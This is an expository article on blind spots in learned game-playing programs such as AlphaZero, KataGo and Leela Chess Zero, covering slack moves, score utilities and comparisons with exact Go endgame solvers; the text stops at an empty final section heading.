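# Blind spots of learned game-playing systems for moves with small or delayed benefits

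## How a learned program values a move, and what counts as a blind spot

Some computer programs learn a board game from only its rules, by playing millions of games against copies of themselves. The best-known are from the company DeepMind. Its Go program AlphaGo, which had also learned from human games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016. Its successors learned without human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a single method that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from random play and within 24 hours defeated a champion program in each. *Minibal* (2026), a paper on programs that aim for balanced games, calls this design a dominant template for superhuman play in games where nothing is hidden. DeepMind never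 released AlphaZero's code, so outside researchers often use two open-source programs built the same way, KataGo for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess.

A program can play better than any human and still make mistakes. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four, a game small enough for an exact solver to compute the provably best move. Their program played well by ordinary standards but matched the solver on only 1,700 of 2,165 moves, or 78.5%. The errors differ in severity and kind. Some make almost no difference, while others throw away a won game. Some are slips, while others would recur whenever an opponent set up the same sort of position. Telling these errors apart requires knowing how such a program chooses a move.

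### Two networks, trained on the final result

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the basic architecture of game-playing programs to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible continuations, and an evaluation function scores how good each position is. For decades, human experts wrote the evaluation functions of chess programs by hand. AlphaZero also uses a search function and an evaluation function, but it learns the evaluation function.

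The learned part is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes a board position and returns two outputs. One is a probability for each legal move, called the move's prior, which indicates how much the move deserves consideration. The other is the position's value, a single number between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). The policy network produces the priors and the value network produces the value, although in AlphaZero the two networks share most of their parameters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that the priors limit how many moves the search considers at each turn, and the value limits how far ahead it has to look.

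Training works by self-play. The program plays both sides of a game, using its current network and a search to choose each move. When the game ends, the rules supply a result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this quantity, for every position it samples from the games:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a small penalty on large parameters

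Here v is the value network's output, p(a) is the prior of move a, and π(a) is the share of the search's effort spent on move a. Reducing the first term pulls the value towards the final result, and reducing the second pulls the priors towards the search's shares π. The search usually plays a little better than the network alone. As *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes, the new games are therefore slightly better than the ones the network has learned from, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero trained this way on 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go.

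The value network gets little information from each game. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), the paper that introduced KataGo, points out that a game provides "only one noisy binary result", however many moves it lasted. Every position in a won game gets the same label, including positions in which the winner had just blundered and the opponent failed to notice. The label also omits the margin of victory, so a narrow win counts the same as a crushing one.

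### The search rule

The search is a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one pass at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into the value of every move along the path. At each step the pass takes the move with the highest score under this rule, given here in Wu's version:

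score(a) = V(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

V(a) is the average value of all positions examined so far beyond move a, and P(a) is the move's prior. N(a) is the move's visits, the number of search passes that have gone through it, and N is the total for all moves in the position. The second term is an exploration bonus that is proportional to the prior and shrinks as the move's visits increase. The constant c sets the weight of this term, and KataGo uses 1.1. After a fixed number of passes (AlphaZero used 800 per move in training), the program in match play makes the move with the most visits.

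In one real chess position, the two terms favour different moves. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) reproduces AlphaZero's figures for this position, where the best move is to d5 but the policy network favours a move to d3. Suppose the search has made 16 passes, including one through each of these two moves, and the values V are AlphaZero's estimates after 64 positions. A win probability of 60.1% becomes 0.202 on the scale from −1 to +1.

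| | Move to d3 | Move to d5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior P | 0.298 | 0.102 |
| Estimated chance of winning | 60.1% | 87.1% |
| Value V | 0.202 | 0.742 |
| Bonus: 1.1 × P × √16 / (1 + 1) | 0.655 | 0.225 |
| Score | 0.857 | 0.967 |

The next pass goes to d5 because its higher value more than makes up for a bonus only a third as large as d3's. If the network had given both moves the same value, the search would have returned to d3 until it had five visits before visiting d5 a second time. With equal values, visits end up roughly in proportion to the priors, so the search does little except confirm what the policy network already favoured. If d5's first evaluation had been worse than d3's, its second visit would have come even later.

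The same thing can happen in training. AlphaZero and KataGo add random noise to the priors at the top of the tree so that unlikely moves get a trial. Wu observed in informal tests that a good move found this way could still get a poor first evaluation, and the search would then drop it without discovering that it was good. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of visits to any move that has been visited once. Without a measure like this, the policy network learns a low prior for the neglected move, which makes the next search even less likely to try it.

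Extra search usually corrects the network's mistakes. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaZero averages its evaluations over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel. Older chess programs used a minimax search, which assumes best play by both sides and so can carry the single worst evaluation error up to the decision. But averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions. If the network misjudges a feature of the board in the same way wherever it appears, the error remains in the average. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes a similar condition for the whole training cycle, in which search improves the policy only as long as the value estimates are accurate enough.

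### The rules of Go that matter

Much of the evidence on these failures comes from Go. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones do not move once placed. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

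Under the rules KataGo uses, each player scores one point at the end of the game for every intersection their stones occupy or surround. The surrounded area is called territory. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation points called komi, typically 7.5. The half point rules out a tie. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and may start with several handicap stones on the board. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by eighty.

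Late in the game, the main borders are fixed and only small, largely independent contests remain in different parts of the board. Suppose three are left and Black is to move. Playing first gains six points in contest A, four in B and one in C. If Black takes A, White takes B and Black takes C, Black gains a net 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 points. If Black starts with B instead, White takes A and Black takes C, so Black's net result is 4 − 6 + 1 = −1 point. Each contest is simple on its own, and the skill is in ranking them to get the best total.

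### Value gap and delay

The value gap is the true value of the best move minus the true value of another move. In the example the gap between starting with A and starting with B is four points. It can also be a difference in the probability of winning, and then the answer depends on the rest of the board. If Black stood half a point ahead after komi, A wins the game by 3.5 points and B loses it by half a point, so with correct play afterwards the gap is the whole game. If Black stood 20.5 points ahead, both moves win and the gap is zero. A network trained only on wins and losses has no reason to distinguish A from B in that second case. (KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score, which supplies part of the missing information.)

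A solver can compute the true value of every move in Connect Four. Nobody can do this for a full Go board, so researchers use a longer search or a stronger program instead, and its errors affect the measured gap between the learned program's estimate and the true value.

Delay is the number of moves between playing a move and its benefit showing in the position or the score. It varies independently of the value gap. For example, the gap is small and there is almost no delay in a Go endgame with only a two-point and a one-point contest left. Choosing the wrong one loses two points, and the loss shows on the board as soon as the opponent replies.

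Zhou and Riis give an example of a large gap with a long delay, a chess position from a game between Leela Chess Zero and the conventional engine Stockfish. White could force checkmate in five moves, starting with a quiet rook move to c2. The mate comes eight single moves after that, counting both players. Leela's policy network gave the rook move a prior of 16.5% and a check on a5 a prior of 35.9%, and the search examined more than a million positions without finding the mate. Zhou and Riis call the program's choice a blunder, though they do not give an exact value for the position after it. A large gap can also come with a short delay. In another of their positions, White mates in two by giving up the queen. Leela's policy network initially gave a knight move a prior of 60.7%, but the search found the mate after 15 positions.

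### Three tests for a blind spot

A blind spot is a systematic, confident error that remains after moderate extra search, say a few times the usual number of visits. An error is systematic if it recurs across a recognisable kind of position, and confident if the program's outputs clearly favour the wrong judgement rather than staying near an even chance.

In machine learning, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) use the term more narrowly. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, it refers to regions where a system makes unexpected errors because its training environment differs from the real world. Their example is a self-driving car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the car confidently drives on when it should pull over, because its inputs do not distinguish an ambulance from other vehicles. They assume that such errors are not random but go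 along with features the system can detect, such as a vehicle's size, which makes the errors predictable. Blind spots in games also produce systematic, confident errors, but the cause is different, at least not directly the same. A Go program receives the complete board, so its errors come from what the network has learned to do with that input. In the paper's experiments, an action counts as acceptable if its value is within a set tolerance of the best action's value, so the method does not count value gaps smaller than the tolerance as errors.

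Random error is easy to mistake for a blind spot, and a raw count of mistakes cannot separate the two. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, built a statistical model to do so. They trained a simulated agent to collect green objects and avoid red ones, made it unable to detect colour, and had it act at random 10% of the time. From 100 observations, their model assigned a 70% probability to the correct diagnosis, that only colour was missing, but it estimated the rate of random actions at 40%. A version that left out noise did worse. When the agent acted more erratically, that version attributed the random errors to additional blind spots that did not exist. The test used a grid with one object, which is far simpler than Go, but anyone who infers a pattern from a few lost games could also mistake random errors for a blind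 spot.

The search test excludes many errors that look serious in the raw network. Zhou and Riis analyse a chess position built to behave like Nim, a counting game in which players remove counters from heaps. Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%. However, the value network gave the winning pawn move a 90.3% chance of success, and the search switched to that move after examining a few positions. The complete program therefore does not share the policy network's fault in this position.

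Zhou and Riis count their mate in five as a blind spot, but it is a harder case. It passes the search test by a wide margin. The evidence on confidence is weaker, because the value network rated the winning move and the check almost equally, at 63.5% and 64.5%. A single position also cannot show whether the error is systematic, so this one is only a good candidate, unlike the encircled groups that trained opponents have repeatedly used to beat KataGo.

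Losing to a stronger player is not proof of a blind spot. AlphaZero beat an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero after three days of training, by 60 games to 40 at Go, and a difference in strength is enough to explain those 60 losses. A loss to a much weaker opponent is more suspicious. It can happen because a program can win from the normal starting position without being able to play well in most of the positions the rules allow. Zhou and Riis call a player who can win from the starting position a champion, and one who finds the best move in any position an expert. Their example is a game of Nim with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one, where the player who takes the last counter wins. The first player only has to empty the heap of two, leaving an even number of single counters, and a program can memorise that opening quickly. Playing well from an arbitrary later position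 requires determining whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn. Kong and colleagues also found weaker play in unfamiliar positions in Connect Four, where their program's agreement with the solver fell from 78.5% in its own games to 59% in a small sample of positions reached by random moves (33 of 56).

Indifference that comes from the program's objective should also not count as a blind spot. A program trained only to maximise its chance of winning values a win by one point the same as a win by thirty, and a quick win the same as a slow one. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes this tendency to put win rate ahead of speed and reports a remedy, a network named Faster-to-Life whose training rewards winning in fewer moves. The remedy changes the program's goal rather than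 correcting a misjudgement. The same indifference often explains what Go players call slack moves, which give away points in a won game and are errors only by a standard the program was not trained to meet.

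## Moves that give up points without giving up the win

Slack moves arise in Go because a point or two greatly affects the chance of winning in a close game but hardly changes it when one side has a large lead.

### From points to win probability

Suppose a program expects to win by m points, and the final margin follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on m with a standard deviation of 5 points. About two-thirds of such games then end within 5 points of m. The chance of winning is Φ(m/5), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A move that gives up 2 points lowers that chance to Φ((m − 2)/5).

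| Expected lead | Chance of winning | After giving up 2 points | Cost in percentage points | Visits to the better move, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 34.5% | 15.5 | about 740 |
| 10 | 97.7% | 94.5% | 3.2 | about 550 |
| 20 | 99.997% | 99.984% | 0.013 | about 270 |

The last column applies the search rule from the previous section to a choice between two moves, the correct one and one that loses 2 points. It assumes that the policy network gives the worse move twice the prior of the better one, and that the value estimates are exact. In an even game, the search easily favors the correct move despite its lower prior. With a lead of 20 points, the worse move receives about 530 visits and the program plays it. The two values then differ by only 0.00025 on the scale from −1 to +1, while the exploration bonuses are around 0.04, so the priors determine which move gets more visits.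 A real value network also makes errors, probably much larger than 0.00025.

The effect of a 2-point mistake on the win probability also depends on how much of the game remains. In an even game, if the standard deviation is 15 points, as it might be early on, the mistake lowers the win probability by 5.3 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the drop is 34 percentage points. In *Score mean versus probability*, a post on a Go forum, Gomoto gives this as a reason to study games using KataGo's point estimates, with the win probabilities switched off.

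### Won games that programs prolonged

The clearest examples come from Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Hex has no points, so a slack move that keeps the win can only delay it. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero-style program on a 9×9 board. In one position the program could win at once by completing its chain, but in most of 100 runs of its search it favoured another move, which guaranteed the win one turn later.

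In a second position, the program already had an unbreakable connection between its sides. It valued every move above 0.99 on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0.99 is equivalent to a 99.5% chance of winning (a figure caption puts most of the values above 0.98). Lovering and colleagues let the program finish the game against itself 100 times, and in 49 of them it took more moves than it needed. The program's training objective did not reward quicker wins. MoHex, an older Hex program, avoids this delay because its programmers gave it a rule to complete a winning connection.

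A program that passes up an immediate win might not have recognised it. To check, Lovering and colleagues built positions in which the program would lose unless it used a particular connecting pattern. By the end of training, it could use every pattern they tested this way, but it used them less often when it had another way to win. This suggests that in those cases it was indifferent to the pattern rather than unable to recognise it. The evidence is less clear for dead cells, which are empty cells that cannot affect the result whoever fills them. The fully trained program still played into dead or similarly useless cells in 25% of the relevant tests. It did not have to avoid these cells to win, so it may have failed to recognise them or had no reason to avoid them.

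The same paper discusses the second game of AlphaGo's Go match with Lee Sedol, in which commentators called the program's move 167, of 211, "slack". Lovering and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo wasted the move because it already rated the game as won. They infer this from AlphaGo's objective, so the example is weaker evidence than the Hex positions, where they could inspect the program's values.

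In chess, slack play has put won games at risk. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess programs that do not search. They had Stockfish estimate the win percentage of every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, then trained transformers (the kind of neural network used in language models) to predict these estimates. The program plays the move with the highest predicted win percentage. Their largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast games against humans.

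The predictions fall into 128 equal bins, and the top bin covers everything above about 99.2%. Under the conversion formula that Ruoss and colleagues used, a lead worth about 13 pawns reaches that bin. They also labelled every forced checkmate as 100%, regardless of its length. In one game, their smallest network could have mated in three moves but chose a check that led to mate in five. The longer mate would also have won if the program had followed it through. But the network has no record of its earlier moves, so it might switch plans on the next turn. Ruoss and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to finish a virtually certain win, and that longer games gave it more chances to make a mistake and draw or even lose. They do not say how many games this affected.

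As a workaround, if the network rates its five best moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluations confirm this, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. This restores a consistent plan but uses the search that the network was meant to do without. The indifference has a different cause than in Hex. This network never learned from self-play, and it could not distinguish a quick mate from a slow one because its training labels did not.

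### The case that slack moves are rational

Lovering and colleagues argue that AlphaGo's move 167 and the slow Hex moves are not necessarily mistakes, because the program can still win. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The program's task is to win, and all wins count the same.
2. The slack move and the best move lead to a win with equal, or almost equal, probability.
3. The program's estimates of those probabilities are accurate.
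4. Choosing either of two moves that serve the task equally well is not an error.

It follows that a slack move is not a misjudgement and so cannot be a blind spot. The first premise is true of AlphaZero by construction. The second can be proved in a solved position and is usually plausible in a Go game with a large lead.

Some moves that look slack actually raise the chance of winning. With the 10-point lead in the table, that chance is 97.7%. A quiet move might give up 2 points but settle the last uncertain fight, reducing the standard deviation from 5 points to 3. The expected lead falls to 8 points, but the chance of winning rises to 99.6%. A commentator who counts points would call this move slack, but it is the right one for a player who only needs to win.

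### How small concessions can lose a game

Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) object in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* that slack moves can occasionally erode an advantage until the result changes. They don't report how many games this affects.

If the estimates are accurate, this should be rare. A program 20 points ahead can make five 2-point concessions and still have a 97.7% chance of winning. The next concession would lower that chance by 3.2 percentage points, which the search would detect. The danger comes when the program overestimates its lead. Suppose it estimates a lead of 20 points but is only 8 ahead, because it has evaluated a group wrongly. It still calculates that a 2-point concession lowers its chance of winning by 0.013 percentage points, when the true drop is 6. Extra points protect against errors that the program cannot detect, but a program that maximises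 win probability assigns no value to that protection.

Estimates in lopsided positions may be less reliable because training includes fewer such positions. AlphaZero resigned games it evaluated as lost. Wu had KataGo play such games to the end, but with a reduced search and fewer training examples. Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning had stayed below 5% for five turns, KataGo kept a smaller share of positions for training as that chance fell, down to 10% as it approached zero. This does not show that the estimates are poor, but the argument for slack moves depends most on their accuracy in won positions.

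The experiment by Schmidt and colleagues shows a different problem, one that arises even when the program is right about every individual move. The experiment used a simplified chess endgame on a board 3 squares wide and 9 high. Each side has only a king, and a player wins by reaching the far edge or capturing the other king. A game with no winner after 180 single moves is a draw. Programs trained only on the result went through a stage in which, against a perfect opponent, they delayed the end until they ran out of time. They eventually unlearned this.

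The fourth premise needs a qualification, because a program can preserve a theoretical win on every turn without ever winning. In Hex the board eventually fills up, so the delay must end. Chess has no such guarantee, and a game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times.

### Adjusting komi during the search

Go programmers have an old remedy called dynamic komi. When a program's estimated chance of winning leaves a set range, such as 40% to 60%, the program changes the komi it uses in its search. A program leading by 20 points as Black might add 20 points to White's komi. The position then looks even, and giving up 2 points lowers the program's estimated chance of winning by 15.5 percentage points instead of 0.013. Schmidt and colleagues describe SAI, a Go program that applies the same idea by awarding artificial bonus points to the losing side.

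A network can do this only if it has learned to evaluate positions under different komi. KataGo's network takes komi as an input. In training, Wu drew komi from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, and widened the standard deviation to 10 in 5% of games.

Dynamic komi can hide a move's risk, because the program is trying to win a game with the wrong score. Suppose it leads by 10 points and adjusts komi to make the position look even. A reckless move that leaves the expected margin unchanged but triples the standard deviation from 5 to 15 points still appears to give a 50% chance of winning. In the real game, it reduces that chance from 97.7% to 74.8%. In match play, KataGo by default uses the komi it is given, and it discourages slack moves in another way.

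### KataGo's utility for score

KataGo adds a reward for points to its reward for winning. If x is the final margin, a win contributes +1 and a loss −1, and the score contributes:

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here b is the width of the board, and c sets how much points matter. The arctan function rises steeply around x₀ and flattens on both sides. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin its network predicts, so the steep part is always near the current score. For each position it examines, the network predicts the mean and standard deviation of the final margin. KataGo averages the score reward over that distribution, then searches for the move with the highest total.

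With c at 0.4, the value Wu used for most of training, giving up 2 points on a 19×19 board lowers the score reward by about 0.027, ignoring the spread of outcomes. At a lead of 20 this is about a hundred times the loss in the win term, so the correct endgame move now has a clearly higher value. In an even game the same concession lowers the win term by 0.31, and the score reward hardly matters. Because the reward curve flattens, an unlikely gain of 50 points adds little more than a gain of 30, which limits the incentive to gamble for a very large win.

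The program gives up some safety for points. It treats two points as worth about 1.3 percentage points of win probability, since a full swing from certain loss to certain win is worth 2 units of utility. It would still make the safe trade described earlier, which gained 1.9 percentage points for 2 points of territory, but it would not make one that gained only 1 percentage point. Schmidt and colleagues call KataGo's curve ad hoc and hand-tuned, but say it works well in practice. Wu introduced the curve to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play, and KataGo's project description also lists less slack play when winning as a benefit.

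The feature remains in later versions with some changes. In a May 2024 copy of KataGo's example settings, *gtp_example.cfg*, the default weights are 1.0 for winning, 0.30 for a score reward with a moving centre and 0.10 for one with a static centre. The moving centre is 20% closer to zero than the expected margin, so a program leading by 20 points would centre it on 16. A separate half-point bonus discourages moves that waste time in the program's own territory at the end of the game. These defaults may have changed since then, as KataGo 1.18.1 was out by August 2026.

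By default, KataGo cuts its search to as little as 40% of the usual amount when it is winning by a wide margin, so that human opponents wait less. According to the settings file, this feature should be off in controlled matches. Anyone measuring slack moves should also switch it off, because they may otherwise mistake the effect of a shorter search for indifference to points.

### Predicting how long the game will last

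In chess, where the margin of victory has no meaning, the natural secondary goal is a quick win. Leela Chess Zero now has a network output that predicts the number of moves left, and its search can use this to choose between moves of nearly equal value. Schmidt and colleagues built a related system and explain it step by step. Their network predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. It also predicts how many single moves remain if the game ends in a win, and how many if it ends in a loss. For one position the predictions might be a 60% chance of winning in 11 moves, a 35% chance of losing in 14 and a 5% chance of a draw. The value of the position is then:

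0.60 × F(win in 11) + 0.35 × F(loss in 14) + 0.05 × F(draw)

The reward F for each outcome is based on a ranking that puts quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones. F is the fraction of recent self-play games that ended worse for the side receiving the reward, so nobody has to decide in advance how much a faster win is worth.

In the king endgame, this system learned to win quickly, but learning was slow at first because random early games provide little to rank. A program trained with a hand-set reward for speed also reached perfect play, and did so quickly, but that reward matched the measure Schmidt and colleagues used for the final evaluation. With ranking, the difference between a slow loss and a slow win can be as small as the difference between two wins of different lengths, so a program might risk the game to save a few moves. The researchers tested a version with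 an extra bonus for winning, which learned faster at first and then stalled for a while. This version again required someone to choose the size of a reward.

Shih, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games*, use a set of deadlines to solve life-and-death problems, Go puzzles in which one side must make a group safe. The value network in their Faster to Life method estimates the chance of success within 1 move, within 2 moves, and so on up to 30. If the group becomes safe on move 12, training counts that as a success for every deadline from 12 upwards and a failure for every shorter one. During self-play, the program aims for one deadline at a time and adjusts it to keep its success rate near 50%, just as dynamic komi adjusts the score.

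Shih and colleagues wanted short solutions because their program has to prove that the group survives every possible reply, and a longer solution means more replies to check. On 20 small-board problems, the method raised the number solved from 5 to all 20, with both versions also using a technique for ignoring irrelevant parts of the board. On 106 full-board problems, the number rose from 36 to 68, but this comparison isolates the method's effect less well. The weaker version used a network trained for ordinary Go, while the stronger one used a network trained on life-and-death problems and given extra inputs marking the stones to save. The approach needs a network trained for a specific goal, so it is more useful for solving puzzles than for preventing slack moves in ordinary play.

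### When the program is behind

The curve is just as flat for the losing side. At 20 points behind, giving up another 2 points lowers the win probability by less than 0.003 percentage points. Training only on results therefore does little to teach a program to defend stubbornly. Schmidt and colleagues found that, even at the end of training, such programs did not put up the best resistance in lost positions in their king endgame. This matters only against an opponent who makes mistakes, because a perfect opponent would win anyway.

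A losing player should usually take risks, and a program that maximises win probability will do so as long as it can measure the benefit. Suppose it is 10 points behind and the final margin has the usual standard deviation of 5 points, which gives it a 2.3% chance of winning. A risky invasion might lose 2 points on average but double the standard deviation to 10. That raises the chance to 11.5%, so the invasion is correct. At 40 points behind, the same invasion raises the chance from practically zero to about 0.001%. A value network with any realistic error cannot detect that small a difference between the invasion and a safer move, so the choice depends on the priors.

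KataGo's score reward breaks this tie, but in favour of the quiet move. When KataGo is 40 points behind, invading loses 2 points on average, which lowers the score term by about 0.02, hundreds of times the gain in the win term. The program tends to protect its score and lose by less, which fits Korean professional Shin Jin-seo's remark that KataGo avoids desperate risks.

Handicap games make this a practical problem, since White starts far behind and has to rely on Black's mistakes. Self-play estimates assume an opponent as strong as the program, so they understate White's chances against a weaker player. By default, KataGo corrects for this by taking a handicap or unusual komi as a sign that the players differ in strength. It then adjusts its estimates and plays more aggressively or more safely. According to the settings file, this greatly improves KataGo's strength in handicap games, but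 the file gives no figures. The correction does not apply when KataGo is analysing games, because it would bias the evaluations. In match play, it depends on the handicap being a fair guide to the opponent's strength.

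## Small differences in value, measured against perfect play

In some late Go endgames, a solver can compute the best move exactly, and researchers have used these positions to compare strong programs with perfect play. When a program leads by only half a point, giving up a single point loses the game, so even a program that plays slack moves when far ahead needs to find the right move.

### Go endgames as sums of local games

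Müller and Gasser (1996) write in *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames* that choosing between the independent local fights of a late endgame can be too hard even for professionals, because the move with the best local score may give the opponent the initiative elsewhere. Searching every order of play is feasible only in trivial cases. One problem discussed below has 29 local fights, which could be played in 29 factorial orders, or about 9 × 10³⁰, even if each needed only one move.

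Combinatorial game theory avoids this by analysing each fight separately. It treats the board as a sum of local games, and on each turn a player moves in one of them. Müller and Gasser's program first finds the stones that the opponent cannot capture and the territory those stones secure. Each connected region that remains is a local game. The program works through the possible sequences of moves in each region, including those where one player moves twice in a row, since the opponent may have played elsewhere. It then scores the final positions and works backwards from them.

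A region of n empty points has roughly 2ⁿ × n! move sequences but at most 3ⁿ arrangements of stones. For ten points, that is roughly 3.7 billion sequences and at most 59,049 arrangements, so the program saves a great deal of work by recognising positions it has already analysed. It also discards moves that are provably worse than others.

The value of a local game has the form {a | b}, where a is the result if Black moves first and b is the result if White does. Either result can itself be an unfinished game. A move's incentive is how much it improves the local game for the player who makes it. If a move turns G into G′, its incentive is G′ − G for Black and G − G′ for White. Incentives are games rather than plain numbers, so sometimes two incentives differ but neither is larger. When one move's incentive dominates all the others, the solver plays that move without further search. Otherwise,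 it searches among the moves whose incentives are not dominated.

The basic theory does not allow repeated positions, so it excludes many fights over a ko, a shape in which the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever.

### Two corridors

A corridor is a row of empty points between Black's safe stones, open to White at one end. Suppose a short corridor has two empty points and a long one has three, and that only surrounded empty points count, as under Japanese rules. If Black blocks the entrance of the short corridor, one point of territory remains. If White enters first, the remaining point is worth nothing. The short corridor's value is therefore {1 | 0}. If Black blocks the long corridor, two points remain. If White enters first, a short corridor remains, so the long corridor's value is {2 | {1 | 0}}.

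If White moves first and enters the long corridor, two short corridors remain. Black blocks one, White enters the other, and Black ends with 1 point. If White enters the short corridor instead, Black blocks the long one and keeps 2 points. If White is 1.5 points ahead on the rest of the board, entering the long corridor wins the game by half a point, while entering the short one loses it by half a point.

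The solver can find this without playing out the combinations. For corridors, a move's average gain gives most of the information needed. This gain is how far the move shifts the local game's average value, which is the midpoint between its average values after a Black move and after a White move.

| Points Black keeps by blocking | Average value | Average gain from moving there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
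| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 3.0625 | 0.9375 |

The longer corridor is always the better place to move, but the advantage halves with each extra point of length, from 1/4 to 1/8 to 1/16. A player who only estimates these gains will find long corridors hard to rank.

A move can also be right without having the largest gain. If Black moves first in the example, blocking either corridor leads to 2 points. If there is a second short corridor, the choice matters again, because blocking the long one first leads to 3 points, while blocking a short one first leads to 2.

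### KataGo against an exact solver

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested KataGo on 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. The solver needs clearly separated regions, so Husna and Müller also used modified versions with the same local values but unmistakably safe walls. They created 126 more positions by having the solver play perfect games from nine of the modified problems. Another 371 came from versions of problem C.11, which has 29 local fights, with some already settled.

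A strong network was compared with a much smaller, weaker one. The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo chose an optimal move, averaged over five runs.

| Positions | Weak network alone | Weak, 100 visits | Strong network alone | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
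| 126 from perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 from simplified C.11 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The larger sets are much easier. Most of the 22 problems have only one or two winning moves, while positions in the larger sets often have four to ten, and many have fewer fights left. The high scores on those sets therefore measure KataGo's precision less well than the scores in the first two rows.

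The strong network was among the strongest available in October 2022, according to *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024), the master's thesis on which the paper is based. These percentages are for that network and may not apply to the newer versions KataGo's developers have released since.

Husna and Müller next looked only at positions where one incentive dominates. For each move, they checked whether it led to the best final score against perfect play and whether it had the best incentive.

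| Strong network | Best final score | Best incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect games, no search | 92.6% | 82.4% |
| Perfect games, 100 visits | 97.6% | 85.0% |
| Simplified C.11, no search | 100% | 72.8% |
| Simplified C.11, 100 visits | 100% | 73.8% |

On the C.11 positions KataGo never damaged the result, yet in more than a quarter of them it passed over the locally best move. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo finds any move that wins without the policy network learning small differences in strength. That is harmless in these positions, because several moves lead to the same score. In most of the original problems only one or two moves win, and there the strong network without search failed about 40% of the time. (The thesis counts 125 perfect-game positions with a dominating incentive and 8 without, out of 126, so small differences in that set deserve little weight.)

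KataGo also played White against the solver, starting from winning positions. It won all 333 games from the simplified C.11 set, but only 109 of 120 (90.8%) from the perfect-game set. The paper gives the search as 500 visits per move, and the thesis gives it as 100. KataGo can lose this many games despite high accuracy per move, because White has to find a winning move on every turn. At 98.3% accuracy with independent errors, the chance of keeping the win falls to about 90.8% after five or six decisions.

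Husna attributes one of the losses, from a simple 9×9 position, to long corridors. More generally, Husna and Müller report that the network has not learned the relative values of moves in such corridors and often prefers a simple capture worth slightly less. A blind spot has to be a recognisable kind of error, and this is one, although they do not count how many of the network's mistakes fit the description.

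### Longer searches that did not help

Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. Accuracy rose steadily with the weak network but reached only about 60% on the original and modified problems, while with the strong network it rose at first and then fell.

The fall is surprising but is based on little data. With 22 problems in a set, a single problem changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, and Husna reports that success rates varied by 20% to 30% between runs. Husna and Müller conclude that in several endgames KataGo finds a correct move partly by chance, even with a large search. Some problems remained unsolved at every search size, which is a more reliable finding.

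In Problem C.3, White's only winning move is K1. In their talk *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues give KataGo's prior for K1 as 10%, against 35%, 17% and 11% for three losing moves. The search ran past 200,000 visits, moving between those three losing moves without settling on K1. After 25,600 visits it spent almost all its effort on F11. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed around 30% to 34%, when the correct figure for K1 is 100%.

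Four moves win in the modified version of C.11. KataGo began choosing one of them, P9, at 1,600 visits, but switched to a losing move, C5, in deeper searches. It gave high win probabilities to the losing moves as well as the winning ones.

Both errors easily meet the requirement that a blind spot persist under extra search. The evidence on confidence is mixed. A win probability of one third is far from a firm judgement that White is lost, and in C.11 the estimates for the moves are nearly equal. Some errors made without search showed a stronger preference for the wrong move. In modified problem C.22, the strong policy network gave a losing move a probability 49 percentage points higher than that of the only winning move.

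### Chess endgames and Awari

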